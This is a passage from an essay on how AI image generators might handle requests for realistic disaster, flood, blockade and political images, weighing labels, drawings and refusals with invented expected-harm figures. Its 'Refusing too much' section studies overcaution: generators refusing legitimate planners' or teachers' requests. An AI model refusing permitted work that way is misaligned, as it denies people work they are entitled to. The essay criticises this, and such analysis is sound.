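| Phone-style picture as asked | 10 | 1 in 500 | −10 | −190 |
| The same scene with a status label in the frame | 9 | 1 in 2,500 | +5 | −31 |
| Charcoal drawing | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | +4 | −5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the quiet week, the label is the best option. It cuts the expected harm from 20 to 4 and reduces usefulness to the user by 1. A drawing would cut the harm by only 3 more and reduce usefulness by another 4. A company should therefore start with the request as it stands and make a bigger change only while that change prevents more harm than it takes away in usefulness. In the crisis, refusing until it passes is the best of the four options.

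The table overstates the benefit of both labels and refusals, because it leaves out hoaxers who crop out the label or go to another generator. Nobody has measured p for any real generator. If H were 500 instead of 10,000, the phone-style picture would come out narrowly ahead in the quiet week, so the ranking depends heavily on guesses about how bad a false report would be.

Adding up hours also hides who bears the burden. The user chose to make the picture, while the dock workers' families had no say. That is a reason to give the families' hours more weight and to expect the user to accept a line of text for their sake. H should also include Rini's concern, since every false report gives people another reason to doubt the next real one.

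### Features that should change the decision

A feature of a request matters if it changes the benefit, the chance of misuse or the harm.

| Feature | What the user loses without it | Effect on misuse | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live emergency or a date within days | Little, as most planning can wait | Much likelier | Much worse |
| Precise place | A lot for planners, less for others | Likelier | Worse |
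| News or phone style | Usually little | Much likelier | Little change |
| No label | Usually little | Likelier | Little change |
| People shown as victims | Usually little | Little change | Worse |

Timing deserves the most weight because it affects every other consideration. People look for footage during a disaster and have little time to check it. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that when a debris flow hit a valley in Nepal at about 8:30 a.m. on August 26, 2026, the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime.

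Requests for a precise location are the hardest to handle. The location makes a false report more dangerous, but the flood planner needs it, so the model should add a label and seldom refuse. Requests to imitate news or phone footage are much easier to decide, because the imitation helps a copy pass as real and rarely helps anyone plan.

A request to leave out the label can be innocent, but granting it removes a safeguard, so the company should do so only when the scene would alarm nobody.

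According to *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, the harm such images do depends significantly on whether people could mistake them for photographs. Pictures of recognisable people are a partial exception. Rini quotes a Reddit user who wanted to ruin the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov with a deepfake and expected it to work even though everyone would know it was fake. A picture of identifiable residents drowning could hurt them and their families even if it were labelled.

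The effects of these features can multiply. If an emergency makes misuse ten times as likely and a phone-camera style triples it, the two together make it about thirty times as likely, provided the effects are independent.

### A planner's street under one metre of sea-level rise

A planner uploads a photograph of a coastal street and asks to see it "under one metre of sea-level rise". The generator should ask one question about the water, then produce the image with a label in the frame.

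The question matters because one metre of sea-level rise does not mean one metre of water in the street. Roughly, the depth is

high tide + storm surge + sea-level rise − height of the street.

Suppose the street lies 3.2 metres above today's average sea level and an ordinary high tide reaches 1.8 metres. If the sea rises by a metre, the tide will reach 2.8 metres and the street will stay dry. If we ignore flood defences and waves, a storm surge of 1.5 metres on top of that tide would cover the street with 1.1 metres of water. A generator that took the request literally would probably draw a metre of water with or without a storm, and the planner might then show residents a storm flood as if it happened every day.

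The Landscape Institute asks that images of proposed developments fairly represent what people would be likely to see, that the method be transparent, and that viewers can compare the image with a photograph of the present at a matching size. Its most demanding type is a photomontage whose scale others can verify. An image model that adds water without measurements doesn't meet that standard, so the notice should call the picture an illustration unless the planner supplies a mask from a flood model. The Macaulay Institute's *Impact of Wind Turbines* lists five criteria that the landscape researcher Stephen Sheppard proposed for simulations in 1989, which include accuracy and legitimacy as well as "interest".

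The best output would be a single image with today's dry street on the left, the flooded one on the right, and the words "Illustration: storm tide with the sea 1 metre higher than today". Someone could crop it, but an ordinary screenshot would keep the explanation.

### A teacher's blockade of a named port

A teacher preparing a lesson on trade asks for a photorealistic picture of warships blockading Gdańsk. The generator should produce the picture with a notice such as "Classroom scenario, 2026: no blockade has taken place", and also offer a map of the shipping lanes.

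The place is precise and the subject is war, but nobody has to flee a blockade within minutes, and shipping companies can quickly check whether one exists. Perhaps thirty pupils with phones will see the picture and could share it, so the notice should be in the image rather than in the teacher's slides. A drawing would probably serve the lesson equally well, and when two responses are this close, the user's preference should decide.

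If warships were gathering off Gdańsk that week, the generator should instead provide the map, postpone the realistic scene, and tell the teacher why.

### A campaign's picture of a city after an opponent's policy

A political party opposed to a car ban asks for a photorealistic picture of Oxford's High Street five years after the ban, with its shops boarded up. OpenAI's and Midjourney's rules against campaign material might well prohibit this on their services. Comparing the options favours making the picture, with conditions.

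The picture would not cause an emergency, but it could persuade voters, as the experiment with car-free American streets suggests. Persuasion is the purpose of political speech, however, and a blanket ban favours parties that can pay an illustrator. The main risk is that voters mistake one party's guess for a forecast, so the notice should name the source, for example "One party's view of 2031, not a forecast".

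The generator should also keep to what the party says the policy would do. If the party claims that shops will close, the picture can show closed shops, and opponents can dispute the claim. Rioters, a burning bus or an invented newspaper front page would add accusations that nobody has stated or defended. The generator should also leave out the opponent's face, because a synthetic politician seems to announce things the real one never said, as the synthetic Biden did in Posobiec's clip.

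### Phone-style footage during a tsunami warning

While a tsunami warning is in force, someone asks for shaky phone footage of a huge wave hitting a named beach. The generator should refuse, give the warning as the reason, and direct the user to the official warning service.

The Lead Stories report on Gordon's Bay shows how easily such a clip loses its label, and no warning was in force there. During a warning, false footage may cause some people to panic and lead others to think the wave has already come and return to the shore, although tsunamis often arrive as a series of waves. Later, residents may mistake real footage for another fake. With an invented 1 in 20 chance of misuse and a harm of 100,000 hours if it happens, the expected harm is 5,000 hours, and it's hard to think of a benefit that large.

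An emergency agency might want a frightening picture to persuade people to evacuate. It can prepare one in advance, as Tokyo did for Mount Fuji, and publish it through its own channels. The generator shouldn't offer to make an evacuation map instead, since a wrong one could kill people.

This approach works only if the system has access to the warning, so companies could connect their generators to official alerts. A model without that connection should be cautious about any request for a wave at a named beach that looks as if it was filmed on a phone. Producing a labelled scene without the phone style would usually be better than refusing. After the warning ends, the system no longer has that reason to refuse.

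### Hopeful and bleak pictures of the same policy

A company can treat two sides unequally without meaning to. Suppose it allows the picture of the Oxford street with café tables but refuses the one with boarded-up shops because the second looks alarming. Only supporters of the ban then get the picture they asked for.

One check is to swap the sides and ask whether the system would treat a supporter's request for a bleak, traffic-choked street without the ban as it treated the opponent's request. The features above should pass this test because they concern urgency and victims, not mood. An empty street is bleak but shows no emergency. An image of a riot in a named street is urgent whichever side requests it.

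A party whose case rests on predicted violence will face more restrictions than one that promises to plant trees. That seems defensible as long as the rule is based on how a false report would affect people nearby, and the party can still make its prediction in words or in a drawing.

Generators may also favour one side through smaller choices, such as showing hopeful streets in sunshine and bleak ones in drizzle. When a user asks what the High Street would look like without stating a view, the generator could show two outcomes in one image, with the same viewpoint, season, light and number of people. Two pictures can't cover every possibility, but showing both makes it clear that neither is a forecast.

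### Refusing too much

*OVERT* (2025), a test set for text-to-image models with 4,600 harmless and 1,785 unsafe prompts, treats over-refusal as excessive caution about prompts that pose no real safety risk. That definition works for a filter that blocks an innocent request because of one alarming word, but not for the Hamburg flood picture, which does pose a small risk. Refusing a request like that is excessive whenever another response, such as the same scene with a label, would do more good than harm.

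By that standard, if a generator refused the planner, the teacher and the tsunami hoaxer, the first two refusals would be mistakes. The company might never find out, because a false picture leads to a fact-check and a complaint, while nobody reports that a residents' meeting went without a picture. Companies therefore have more reason to fear producing a false picture than refusing a legitimate request, even where wrongful refusals are more common.

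### Purposes that nobody can check

A hoaxer can claim to be a planner. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 people who ask for a picture of a strike on Gdańsk are hoaxers, and the generator asks them all for their purpose. Suppose also that 90% of honest users give a convincing answer and that 60% of hoaxers do. Among those with a convincing answer, the share of hoaxers is

(0.005 × 0.6) ÷ (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33%,

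compared with 0.5% before. The answers have barely changed the odds. (These figures are invented too, but they would have to be very different to make the question a good filter.)

The objection is right that users may lie, but asking can still make the image more useful, as when the planner's answer establishes which storm tide to draw. A company should then choose a response it could defend even if the answer turned out to be a lie. It could defend a labelled image of a flooded street that states the storm tide, but not unlabelled phone-style footage of a strike.

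Some evidence of purpose is harder to fake than a claim made in a chat. A hoaxer is unlikely to have the flood mask from a city's model, and a port authority with a contract has a reputation to lose, a kind of pressure that Rini says keeps people honest. Companies could give such users more freedom, including clean copies for closed exercises. Residents' groups have no contracts, so the ordinary service still has to work for people who can only say what their purpose is.
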